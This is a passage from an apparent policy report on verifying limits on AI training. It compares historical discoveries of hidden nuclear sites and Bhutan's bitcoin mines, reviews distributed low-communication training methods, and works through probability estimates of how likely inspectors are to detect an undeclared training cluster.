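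Better technology would not remove all of these delays. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. Syria's refusal to cooperate and Iran's insistence on the limits of its agreement fit that view. The secret workshops in Tehran fit it less well, because the IAEA could not have asked to visit a place it didn't know about.

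### Bhutan's bitcoin mines

Bhutan is a mountainous country less than half the size of the example country, with abundant hydropower and little industry. Its state investment fund, Druk Holding & Investments, began buying bitcoin mining machines from the manufacturer Bitmain in 2019. According to Brookings, the fund set up four mines: on the site of an abandoned education city, near the Dochula Pass, and near the towns of Trongsa and Dagana. Mining began in 2020. By 2022 the fund had spent more than $200 million on chips, and by mid-2023 its total spending, including power transmission equipment, had reached an estimated $539 million.

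The chips alone cost more than the $175 million of accelerators in the small example cluster. The mines' power use is harder to establish, but it can be roughly estimated. If a machine cost $5,000 and drew 3.3 kW, $200 million would have bought 40,000 machines drawing about 130 MW in total. Prices varied so much in those years that the actual power draw could easily have been half or double that. The mines probably cost about as much as the small cluster and drew several times as much power.

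The outside world learned about Bhutan's Bitcoin mines in stages. In May 2023, Kitco News' *Tiny Bhutan may already be a massive Bitcoin whale* (2023) reported that the fund had acknowledged mining for years, and cited Bhutan's chip imports as a sign that the operation was much larger than an experiment. On the same day, Druk Holding & Investments' *DHI and Bitdeer to Jointly Develop Green Digital Asset Mining Operations* (2023) announced a partnership with Bitdeer, a Singapore-based mining company. Kitco News put the planned capacity of Bitdeer's new facility at 100 MW, a figure sometimes mistaken for the capacity of the older mines.

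Later in 2023, Forbes located what appeared to be the four undisclosed mines. According to Business Insider's *Remote mountain Kingdom of Bhutan is operating secret, state-owned Bitcoin mining facilities* (2023), the reporters combined satellite images from several companies with information from sources who knew about the country's crypto investments. The images showed long, rectangular mining units and cooling equipment among forests and mountains. Such features stand out more in a forest than on an industrial estate.

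The mines had run for about three years before they became widely known, much longer than a 41-day training run, but nobody was obliged to look for them. An inspector who checked server imports, or asked Bitmain where it had sent its machines, would have had good reason to investigate by 2022. But Bhutan had broken no international agreement and had little reason to disguise the purchases, and the fund's managers were willing to talk once reporters asked. The case suggests that journalists with modest means can find such sites, but it doesn't show whether they could find one that a determined violator was hiding.

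### What detection rate do these cases suggest?

The table lists Iran's early workshops and Natanz separately because they were discovered in very different ways. For Natanz, it gives the time until American analysts became suspicious, and for the other cases, the time until the IAEA discovered the facility, it was attacked or it was publicly disclosed.

| Case | What was hidden | How it came to light | Time from start of work |
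|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Enrichment and other weapons facilities | Inspections with special powers after a war | About 9 years |
| Iran, workshops | Centrifuge research in Tehran | Uranium particles and expert analysis, then an admission | 18 years |
| Iran, Natanz | Enrichment plants with about 60,000 m² of buildings | Satellite images and purchase information | About 1 year |
| Libya | Centrifuge program with 10,000 machines on order | Seized shipment, then disclosure by Libya | More than 20 years |
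| Syria | Reactor of about 5 MW | Foreign intelligence | About 6 years |
| Bhutan | Four bitcoin mines | Chip imports, official statements, satellite images and sources | About 3 years |

These are six discoveries in about 58 years of hidden activity, or roughly a 10% chance of discovery per year. If the small example cluster needed a year to set up and then 41 days to train a model, that rate would give an 11% chance of finding it before the run ended.

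The discovery rate looks better for large new sites. Natanz, Dair Alzour and Bhutan's mines were three discoveries in about ten years, or 30% a year. Huawei's campus at Horinger took 20 months from land clearing to operation. At 30% a year, searchers would have about a 40% chance of discovering a project of that length before it began operating. But with only three cases, any chance from about 10% to 77% fits the record.

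These historical rates are for a world without an organized search for such sites. Inspectors who checked new buildings, large electricity customers and server imports every few months should do better. Some countries' searches for illicit cryptocurrency miners suggest that even sites of a few megawatts can be found. The historical rates are more useful as a warning that a facility may not be discovered within months, even if many people know about it.

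### What carries over to training clusters?

Uranium particles gave the IAEA some of its best evidence in Iran and Syria, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Training clusters use much more power than enrichment plants, however, which partly makes up for this. If a centrifuge and its supporting equipment draw about 100 watts, the 50,000 machines planned at Natanz would have needed 5 MW, half as much as the small example cluster and a thirtieth as much as the large one. A plant with 5,000 centrifuges, which the Carnegie Endowment thought could make enough material for two weapons a year, would need only 0.5 MW. Electricity data might therefore reveal a cluster even where it could not reveal a secret enrichment plant.

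The record of finding sites in images is also considerably more encouraging for the large cluster than for the small one. The large cluster would require construction on the scale of Natanz, which American analysts noticed quickly. The small cluster could fit inside an existing building, so it is more like the workshops in Tehran.

Inspectors would have less time to find a hidden training cluster than they had to find hidden centrifuge programs. Iran and Libya each spent about two decades on centrifuges without making a weapon, so even a very late discovery came early enough. A cluster could produce a finished model weeks after its chips were installed. Its owner could then copy the model's files and take them elsewhere, so finding the cluster afterward would not undo the training run.

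But accelerators wear out or fall behind within a few years, whereas enriched uranium remains usable for as long as anyone needs to plan for. An owner who wanted to stay near the frontier would have to keep importing chips, and each purchase would give customs officers and suppliers another chance to notice. If each round of purchases had an independent 30% chance of exposing the cluster, the chance of exposure over three rounds would be 66%. This helps inspectors find a lasting program but does little to reveal a single training run.

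### The cases nobody found

A list of discovered facilities leaves out any that remain secret, so it overstates how often searches succeed. It also understates how long facilities stay hidden, because the ones hidden longest may not have been found yet.

Nobody knows how many secret nuclear weapons programs remain undiscovered. Baker counts seven that have become public. If such a program has a 90% chance of eventually becoming public, we would expect about one more to remain unknown. If the chance is 50%, we would expect about seven more.

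Baker gives two reasons to think few such programs remain unknown. First, a state that wants nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige has to let others know it has them. Of the ten states widely believed to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. Second, new leaders or changed interests may lead a state to reveal an old program, as happened to varying degrees in Brazil, South Africa and Libya.

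The first reason is weaker for AI. A developer can profit from a model, or a government can use it for espionage or research, without revealing where it was trained. An unexpectedly capable model might raise suspicion, but its owner could say it was trained on declared chips. The second reason applies better, since a new government or a former employee could reveal the training, though this could happen years after the run.

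Inspectors could estimate how many sites they had missed by having two teams search the same country separately for data centers of all kinds. Suppose one team finds eight, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's sites, so it probably found about half of all sites, which would make the total about 12. Together the teams found ten, so about two are missing. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to overlook the same places, such as halls inside old factories or on military bases.

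## Can a training run be spread over sites too small to find?

The searches described so far look for a whole cluster at one site. In low-communication training, several sites train one model together but exchange updates only occasionally, so no single site has to be large. Developers have trained models this way over the internet, though the largest published run used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4. The methods will probably work at frontier scale, but no published run has tested them there. If they do work, satellite images and local electricity data will become much weaker evidence. Counting chips will still be useful, because spreading a run over more sites doesn't reduce the total number it needs.

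### Why training normally happens at one site

The usual way to divide a large run is data-parallel training, in which each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model and processes different examples. From its examples, each group calculates a gradient, which indicates how each of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) should change. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. A large run repeats this step many times. DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 steps, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

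Suppose a model has 72 billion parameters, each parameter's update takes up two bytes, and a step lasts 10 seconds:

*Data per exchange = 72 billion × 2 bytes = 144 gigabytes = 1,152 gigabits*

*Bandwidth when exchanging every step = 1,152 gigabits ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 115 Gbps*

Gbps means gigabits per second, and the figure is for traffic in one direction only. Links inside a data center can carry this much, but ordinary internet connections can't. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over typical home connections, with an exchange at every step, would take 5,000 years.

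### Training separately and averaging the changes

Sites need less bandwidth if they exchange updates less often. In local SGD, each site trains its own copy for a fixed number of steps, called H, before the sites average their copies. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method of adjusting a model.) Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, traces local SGD to a 2019 paper by Stich. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed the idea into DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", in 2023. One round of DiLoCo works as follows:

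1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its final parameters from the starting ones, which gives its total change.
4. The sites average their changes.
5. A second updating rule, the outer optimizer, applies the average to the starting copy, and every site continues from the result.

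For M sites, with θ standing for the parameters:

*Average change = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (θ at start − θ at that site after H steps)*

*New θ = outer optimizer (θ at start, average change)*

Suppose one parameter starts at 5.0, and two sites move it to 4.6 and 4.8. The average decrease is 0.3, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 4.7. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so it might lower the parameter a little further if those rounds had lowered it too. This optimizer produces much better models than plain averaging.

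With H = 500, the sites in the bandwidth example exchange updates every 5,000 seconds instead of every 10:

*Bandwidth at H = 500 = 115 Gbps ÷ 500 ≈ 0.23 Gbps*

A business internet connection can carry the traffic between sites for a smaller model. Larger models need proportionally more bandwidth, but a model with a trillion parameters would need only about 3.2 Gbps under the same assumptions.

Less frequent exchanges reduce the model's quality somewhat, because the copies drift apart in between. The DiLoCo paper found only a small loss with up to 500 steps between exchanges, but its models were small. Later developers have been more cautious, and the largest published run used H = 30, which would require about 3.8 Gbps in the example.

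### What later versions changed

DiLoCo lowers the average traffic but not the peak. At the end of each round, all 144 gigabytes still have to move at once while the accelerators wait. Moving them within a minute would take 19 Gbps.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to reduce this problem. The sites exchange one part of the model at a time, which lowers the peak bandwidth they need. They keep training while the data travel, which reduces waiting. They also send the change in each parameter as a 4-bit number, a quarter of the size assumed in the example. Together, these techniques gave about the same quality as ordinary data-parallel training with roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. The experiments trained only two copies of each model, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters.

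Such methods are not always easy to combine. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested one of Streaming DiLoCo's three changes, continuing to train during exchanges, without the other two. Training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model became unstable and failed after 500 to 900 steps. Exchanging the model in parts therefore seems to matter for stability as well as bandwidth.

Streaming DiLoCo still makes all sites keep the same pace, so a slow or broken site delays the rest. Google researchers removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each site trains at its own speed and sends parts of its model to a central synchronizer, which merges whatever has arrived without waiting for the other sites and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that drops out can later fetch the current model and rejoin.

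The researchers tested Decoupled DiLoCo by simulating frequent hardware failures in a system of 1.2 million chips. With the chips split into eight groups, it kept 88% of the system's capacity doing useful work, compared with 58% for a data-parallel system that could also shrink and regrow after failures. Model quality was about the same. Groups using different generations of Google's chips could also train together without loss of quality.

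For inspectors, these two results mean that shutting down one site might slow a run without stopping it, and that older chips missing from a register could contribute alongside newer ones.

### How large have such runs been?

A common rule estimates training compute as six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). The table uses published compute totals where they exist and this rule for Orion-100B.

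| Run | Parameters | Total FLOP | Accelerators | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites | 82% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 8 B200s at each of up to 20 contributors | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | about 7 × 10^20 | 48 A100s in 5 data centers | 82% |
| Grok 4, for comparison | not published | about 5 × 10^26 | Large data center | not published |

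INTELLECT-1 was a fairly standard use of DiLoCo, with H = 100 and 8-bit updates. Its participants trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates.

The strongest demonstration so far is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens with volunteers who could join or leave at any time. At least 70 took part, and an average of 17 contributed to each round. Each site sent only the largest changes and saved the rest for later rounds, which made the updates 146 times smaller. Participants trained for 20 minutes per round and exchanged updates in only 70 seconds.

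The published figures for Covenant-72B's internet connections are not quite consistent. At 146-fold compression, one update is about 2 gigabytes. A participant downloading 19 others' updates in 70 seconds would need more than 4 Gbps, yet Lidin and colleagues give a limit of 500 megabits per second. They may have meant megabytes, which would roughly match. Averaged over the whole round, the downloads come to a modest 0.24 Gbps or so, but sites this small might need faster connections than the stated limits suggest.

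It is hard to say how much spreading the run reduced the model's quality. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models also differ in training data, so the differences in scores can't be attributed to the method alone. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

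Another public effort shows that a large run can complete a lot of training and still produce a weak model. The 40-billion-parameter Consilience model was trained over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%.

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but it trained on only 1.1 billion tokens and used about 700 times less computation. Its developers stopped the run after two days to save money. They used a different approach, in which each site holds only part of the model. Sites with little memory can therefore take part, but they have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Cruz, whose company developed the system, reports in *Orion-100B* that it trained at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one place. The two-day run shows that the system works, but not how good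 a finished model would be.

The companies with the most chips are also interested in distributed training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions using connections of 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The model was small, but this is closer than a volunteer project to what a well-funded developer might do. In a separate simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for data-parallel training.

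None of these runs comes near the frontier. Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. The small example cluster could match Covenant-72B's total in two days, and the large one in about three and a half hours. Covenant-72B would fall below the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft prohibits training, but well above the level at which it requires monitoring. Each participant in the run had at least eight B200s, which together have slightly more computing power than 16 H100s, so each would have had to register.

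### Linking a few very large sites

Some discussions of distributed training concern sites too large to overlook. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would draw 300 to 800 MW, at least twice as much as the large example cluster.

These sites would exchange updates at every step, as in ordinary training. To keep the delay small, they would need 4,800 kilometers of dedicated optical fiber with a capacity of six million Gbps, about 30 times that of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates this network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

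Linking very large sites helps a company that can't get enough electricity in one place. It does little to hinder inspectors, because every site would be visible in satellite images and national electricity data, and much of the fiber construction would be visible too. In the example country, even the smallest of the 23 sites would draw half as much power as the whole country does at peak demand.

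Sites the size of the small example cluster are much harder to find because, at about 10 MW each, they are near the limit of what satellite searches and grid data can detect. Sites with only a few accelerators would be smaller still, and no published method could find them from above. The public internet runs used sites this small, while Google's test used its own data centers. No published run has linked dozens of sites with thousands of accelerators each, so there is no direct measurement of how well that would work, although it is the case that matters most.

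### Could small sites train a frontier model?

Epoch AI thinks training over the internet is probably technically feasible at frontier scale, but that the groups now doing it are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. The largest such runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But the largest network operating in late 2025 had about a third of the effective speed of the small example cluster.

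This forecast offers limited reassurance for verification, because Epoch AI's doubts are about whether volunteers and small companies can gather the hardware, and a government that wanted to break an agreement could buy it. Commercial developers have also had little reason to accept the lower efficiency of distributed training, since they can build large data centers, but an agreement could give some of them a reason.

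Efficiency falls as the number of sites grows, because each site's copy of the model moves in a somewhat different direction and averaging the copies cancels some of the progress. Based on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), Epoch AI estimates that a run spread over eight sites needs 1.5 times as much computation as a run at one site to reach the same quality. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the computation needed by another 1.5, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as a run at one site.

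At that rate, matching the large example cluster would take about 27 clusters the size of the small one, with 189,000 accelerators in total. Without any loss, 15 would be enough. The estimate of 27 extrapolates from a result for eight sites, and the loss may be smaller for larger models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic about the method, supposing as an illustration that 20 sites might cost 30% more than one. A government determined to break an agreement could easily afford that.

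Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread over many sites. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Most of the work is producing the attempts, and sites can do this separately with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Training INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, used more than 800 machines in this way. As developers give this stage a larger share of their computation, small sites could do more of the total work, though developers would still need a good starting model.

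Rahman found in simulations that sites each holding too little hardware to meet proposed reporting thresholds could together exceed proposed training limits, though the cost rises sharply with the size of the run. MIRI, where Rahman works, set the lowest of these thresholds in its own draft, partly to prevent this. If the finding is right, that threshold does not fully prevent it.

The simulations extend far beyond anything developers have tried. Rahman based the main efficiency figures on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. The simulations also assume that the developer has enough training data for runs of 10^26 FLOP, though even the open web may not supply enough new text. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures uncertain, especially above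 10^26 FLOP. A widely spread run also wastes some of its computation, so its model may be less capable than one trained with the same FLOP at a single site. The result is a good reason not to rely only on searching for large sites, but it doesn't show that someone could train a frontier model this way today.

### What inspectors could still see

Spreading a training run over many sites changes where the evidence is and increases the total amount of some kinds of evidence. The table compares the large example cluster with 27 small ones that could do the same work if Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency loss is right.

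| | One large cluster | 27 small clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 | 189,000 |
| Power | 150 MW | about 270 MW |
| Chip cost at $25,000 each | $2.5 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Power of the largest site | 150 MW | about 10 MW |

If all 27 sites were in the example country, they would be easier to notice in national figures than a single large cluster. They would draw 45% of the country's peak electricity demand, and their chips would cost almost twice as much to import as the single cluster's. Inspectors would also see 27 new or altered buildings in a country that builds few large halls. The grid operator would almost certainly notice the rise in demand, even though individual buildings might pass for ordinary businesses.

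If the 27 clusters were in 27 different countries, no national total would show the whole run. Inspectors in each country would face the same weak signals as in a search for the small example cluster. That cluster would be dangerous only if algorithms improved, whereas each of these sites could be contributing to a frontier run today.

A worldwide account of chips would still work if a run were spread over small sites. A less efficient run would need more chips, so more would be missing from the account. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers could also remain effective. An account limited to AI chips would miss consumer hardware, but Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice anyone gathering large amounts of it.

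More sites also need more people. If ten local people at each site know enough to report the training run, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report is about 10% for a single site and 93% for 27 sites. The 93% figure is probably too high, because a technician at one site might see only a modest data center and have no reason to suspect a larger run.

### Can network traffic connect the sites?

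The sites in a run have to exchange data, which might give inspectors another way to find them. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that cloud companies look for large jobs that customers have divided up. Each company would check its customers' identities and record how much computing power each job uses and how much data the jobs exchange. Jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged enough data would count as one, and combined computing power above the limit would lead to an inspection.

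Seferis and Fist argue that even if communication were cut a thousandfold, sites would still exchange detectable amounts of data at regular intervals. In the bandwidth example with H = 500, each site would send 144 gigabytes about every 83 minutes. They acknowledge that their method would fail if sites could train almost independently. They also assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training and that these companies share their records with one another or a regulator.

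Rahman, by contrast, expects monitoring by internet providers to be nearly useless. Both views can be right because they concern different observers. A cloud company knows who rented the accelerators and what hardware they use, while an internet provider sees mostly encrypted data, in amounts normal for many businesses. In a low-capability state, cloud records could reveal a foreign tenant using part of a declared data center for a larger run, but not an undeclared site whose owner runs its own hardware.

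Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of accelerators at declared data centers. The group could still answer users' questions with a finished model, which takes little bandwidth, but it could not exchange training updates efficiently. Inspectors would have to lower the limit each time training came to need less communication, which would bring the limit closer to the bandwidth needed to answer users.

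### Which countermeasures does Rahman prefer?

Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work against private groups and against states:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | high | medium | yes |
| Whistleblower programs | high | low | yes |
| Registration threshold for memory | medium | medium | yes |
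| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | yes |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | high | low | no |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | no |

These ratings are Rahman's judgments and have not been tested in trials. The column for states applies to a low-capability state that hosts part of another government's project, and no measure in that column is rated above medium. Rahman argues for using several measures together, including ordinary financial investigations, because none would stop a determined state by itself.

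Chip tracking comes first because a spread-out run needs more hardware. Switching off location reporting on many chips would itself be a warning sign. Rahman accepts that most current chips lack the necessary features. This gap is more serious because different kinds of chips can be combined in one run.

A newer idea is to set a threshold for memory. Proposed registration thresholds cover only computing speed, but the memory at a site limits how large a model it can train. Rahman would therefore require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing speed were below the existing threshold. The standard training method uses about 12 bytes of memory per parameter, so a cluster of that size could hold a model of roughly 100 billion parameters at most. To stay under the threshold, a developer with a larger model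 would have to divide it among sites, which would require more communication between them. Rahman estimates that the new threshold would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP run by about half and greatly increase the number of sites needed.

The rule would place little burden on most legitimate users, since a normal eight-chip server has about half the threshold amount of memory. It would make no difference to the small example cluster, which is hundreds of times above both thresholds. Inspectors' difficulty there is finding the site, and a registration rule doesn't help them do that.

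Whistleblower programs need no new hardware, and Rahman expects them to become more useful as the number of sites grows. In 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports. Rahman proposes a similar program for unauthorized training runs. It would have limited reach in countries that punish people for contacting foreign authorities.

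Rahman assumes that a developer might train for as long as two years if an agreement slowed progress elsewhere, because the model would not go out of date as quickly. Two years would also give customs officers, witnesses and inspectors many more chances to detect the run than the small cluster's 41 days would.

### What does it mean to clear one country?

When a training run can span several countries, finding no frontier training cluster in one of them is only weak evidence that no frontier run is taking place. That country might host a 27th of the run, or only the central synchronizer, which in Google's system runs on ordinary processors and needs no accelerators.

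A limit that applies only to a training run's total compute could also leave no country clearly responsible. If 27 sites shared a run of 10^26 FLOP equally, each would perform less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP. To prevent this, an agreement could count every site's work toward a single total and make each host responsible for undeclared hardware, whichever run it belonged to. Rahman warns that inspectors who found a site might still be unable to prove that it was part of a larger run.

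Inspectors would therefore do better to set a limit on a country's total undeclared computing power than on the size of each cluster. With a limit only on cluster size, a country could pass while hosting several clusters just below it. Checking the total could never prove that a country had no part in a training run, but it would show how large that part could be.

If inspectors show that each of 150 low-capability states has no more than 7,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, the states together could still have 1.05 million, more than ten large example clusters. Using them all in one run across 150 sites would be less efficient, but by Epoch AI's estimate of the loss they would still be equivalent to about 400,000 at one site, or four large clusters. To show that the combined total is below 100,000, inspectors would have to show that the average is below 670 per country, which they can't do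 with images and electricity data.

That total is a worst case because it assumes hidden hardware in every country. If only 50,000 accelerators were unaccounted for worldwide, the limit would be much lower. Clearing a single country therefore depends partly on how well inspectors can account for chips elsewhere.

A run across many countries also gives inspectors many chances to find part of it. If each of 27 sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 94%. At 1% each, it would be 24%. The chances would not be fully independent, because inspectors whose method misses converted factories in one country will miss them in others if they use the same method there. If national inspectorates did not share their findings, each could dismiss a small anomaly that would look suspicious beside similar ones abroad.

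Finding one site might lead inspectors to the rest. They could use the chips' serial numbers to trace the seller and the buyer's other orders, and the site owner's payments to find other leases. The run might continue without that site, since newer training methods tolerate such a loss. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at once. Under rules like those for challenge inspections, this would require simultaneous requests to several governments, and if one refused, inspectors might be unable to reach part of the run.

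## How confident can the combined evidence make inspectors?

Suppose inspectors have checked the example country's new buildings, electricity use and imports, followed up every suspicion, and found no training cluster. Their confidence that there isn't one should depend on how likely a cluster was before they looked, and how likely their search was to find one if there was one. Nobody has measured either probability for training clusters, so the percentages in the calculations below are only illustrative.

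### What a clean search proves

Let p be the chance that a cluster exists before the search, known as the prior probability, and d the search's detection probability. If the search finds nothing and inspectors have explained every alarm, then:

*Chance that a cluster exists after a clean search = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)*

If the prior probability that a country has a hidden cluster is 2%, and a search has a 90% chance of detecting one, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 0.2%. Of 1,000 such countries, 20 would have a hidden cluster, and the search would find 18 of them and miss two. It would also find nothing in the 980 countries without a cluster, so two of the 982 countries where it found nothing, or about 0.2%, would have one.

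| Prior probability | After a clean search, d = 5% | d = 50% | d = 90% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 29% | 18% | 4.1% | 0.4% |

If the prior is 30%, a search with 90% detection still leaves about a 4% chance that the country hosts an undeclared cluster, which is twice the prior in the first row. Two governments with different priors can therefore agree on how good a search was and still disagree about whether the country is clear.

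Nuclear history offers a rough guide to the prior. Baker counted seven states as pursuing nuclear weapons inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, just under 4% of its roughly 185 non-nuclear-weapon members. That count covers more than half a century, and fewer states were trying at any one time. A training cluster is easier to host than a centrifuge program, which is a reason to set the prior higher. Inspectors would also adjust it for each country, for example if a close ally was under tight monitoring at home. But they mustn't count the same evidence twice, so an odd rise in electricity use that has already raised the prior can't also serve as an alarm.

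### Combining several methods

When methods fail for unrelated reasons, inspectors can multiply their chances of missing a cluster. Suppose satellite images would find it 60% of the time, electricity data 50%, trade and sales records 70%, and human sources 50%:

*Chance that all four miss = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%*

Inspectors using all four kinds of evidence would find 97% of undeclared clusters, although they would find no more than 70% with any one kind. If they initially put the chance that a state hosts such a cluster at 2%, a clean result from all four lowers it to about 0.06%.

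Site visits don't belong in this multiplication. A visit normally follows an alarm, so it can't catch a cluster that raised none, and it adds a step at which detection can fail. If follow-up confirms only nine in ten of the real clusters that raise an alarm, the whole system misses 13% of clusters. That increases the miss rate more than losing any one of the four methods would.

Detection methods seldom fail for completely unrelated reasons. In the worst case, the other three would miss every cluster that the best one misses, so all four together would still miss 30%. Sometimes avoiding one method exposes a cluster to another, as when having its own power plant keeps it out of grid data but makes it visible to satellites.

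### When one government controls the evidence

The host government is the most likely reason for several methods to fail at once. It may own the utility, run the customs service and police the people who might talk. The table assumes that governments conceal half of all hidden clusters and that private owners hide the other half without official help. Each method has the same average performance as before, but its performance now depends on who is hiding the cluster.

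| Method | Average detection | Government conceals the cluster | Government does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Electricity data | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Trade and sales records | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Human sources | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| **Chance that all four miss** | **10%** | **20%** | **0.03%** |

The four methods together now miss 10% of clusters, more than three times as many as before, even though each method alone detects just as many. Governments are concealing nearly all of the missed clusters. If a search finds nothing, the chance that the state hosts an undeclared cluster is now 0.2% rather than 0.06%. If inspectors also know that the government controls every domestic record, the chance is 0.4%.

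Evidence from outside the host's control is therefore worth more than its detection probability suggests. Suppose the government is concealing a cluster and the four methods miss it 20% of the time. A fifth source that the government can't influence, such as a foreign chip maker's accounts, would cut the miss rate to 10% if it found half of all clusters. Another domestic source that found one in ten would cut it only to 18%. Koopmanschap and Barten make a related distinction when they rate search methods, separating what a foreign government can do unilaterally from what requires access to the host's airspace or help from its utility.

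### The two example clusters and a dispersed run

The next table applies the same calculation to the example clusters, assuming a year of searching. A cooperative government here is one that doesn't know about the cluster and hands over its records. The electricity figures differ most between the columns because a utility under orders could leave either cluster out of its records.

| | Large cluster, cooperative government | Large cluster, concealing government | Small cluster, cooperative government | Small cluster, concealing government |
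|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 80% | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Electricity data | 95% | 30% | 60% | 5% |
| Trade and sales records | 80% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Human sources | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| **Chance that all four miss** | **0.1%** | **7%** | **13%** | **48%** |
| **Chance that a cluster exists after a clean search (2% prior)** | **0.002%** | **0.14%** | **0.3%** | **1.0%** |

Given these inputs, inspectors could be quite confident that there was no large cluster, even if they distrusted the government. A year's work would only halve the chance that the government was concealing a small cluster, from 2% to 1%.

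The figure of 0.002%, or one in 50,000, is not credible because it assumes that inspectors have thought of everything that could make all four methods fail at once. If there is a 1% chance of an unforeseen flaw that defeats every method, the search misses 1.1% of large clusters instead of 0.1%, and the chance that a large cluster exists despite a clean result is eleven times as high.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone is dispersing a training run across 27 small clusters, each in a different one of the world's 150 or so low-capability states and concealed by its host. A search of the example country that finds nothing lowers that chance only to 4.6%, because the country probably isn't one of the 27 hosts, and the search would miss a site there about half the time.

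Searching all 150 states would be far more powerful if the 27 sites escaped detection independently, because the chance of missing every one would be less than one in a hundred million. But the owner might well use the same kind of building and the same cover story everywhere. If there is a 10% chance that the owner has found a type of site that these methods detect only 1% of the time, the overall chance that all 27 escape is about 8%. A worldwide search that found nothing would then lower the 5% to 0.4%. Lowering it further would take a different kind of evidence, such as a count of missing chips.

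### Most alarms will be false

Hidden clusters are rare, so even a fairly accurate method produces mostly false alarms. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the chance that a country without a cluster sets off an alarm anyway:

*Share of alarms that are real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)*

If the prior probability that a country hosts an undeclared cluster is 1%, the detection probability is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, then 20 of 2,000 hypothetical countries would have a cluster, and 18 of those would set off an alarm. Another 99 alarms would come from the 1,980 countries without one. Only 18 of the 117 alarms, about 15%, would be real, so such an alarm justifies questioning the government but not accusing it.

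A second alarm from an independent method with the same error rates would raise the chance of a real cluster from 15% to 77%. But inspectors who always waited for both alarms would find 81% of clusters instead of 90%.

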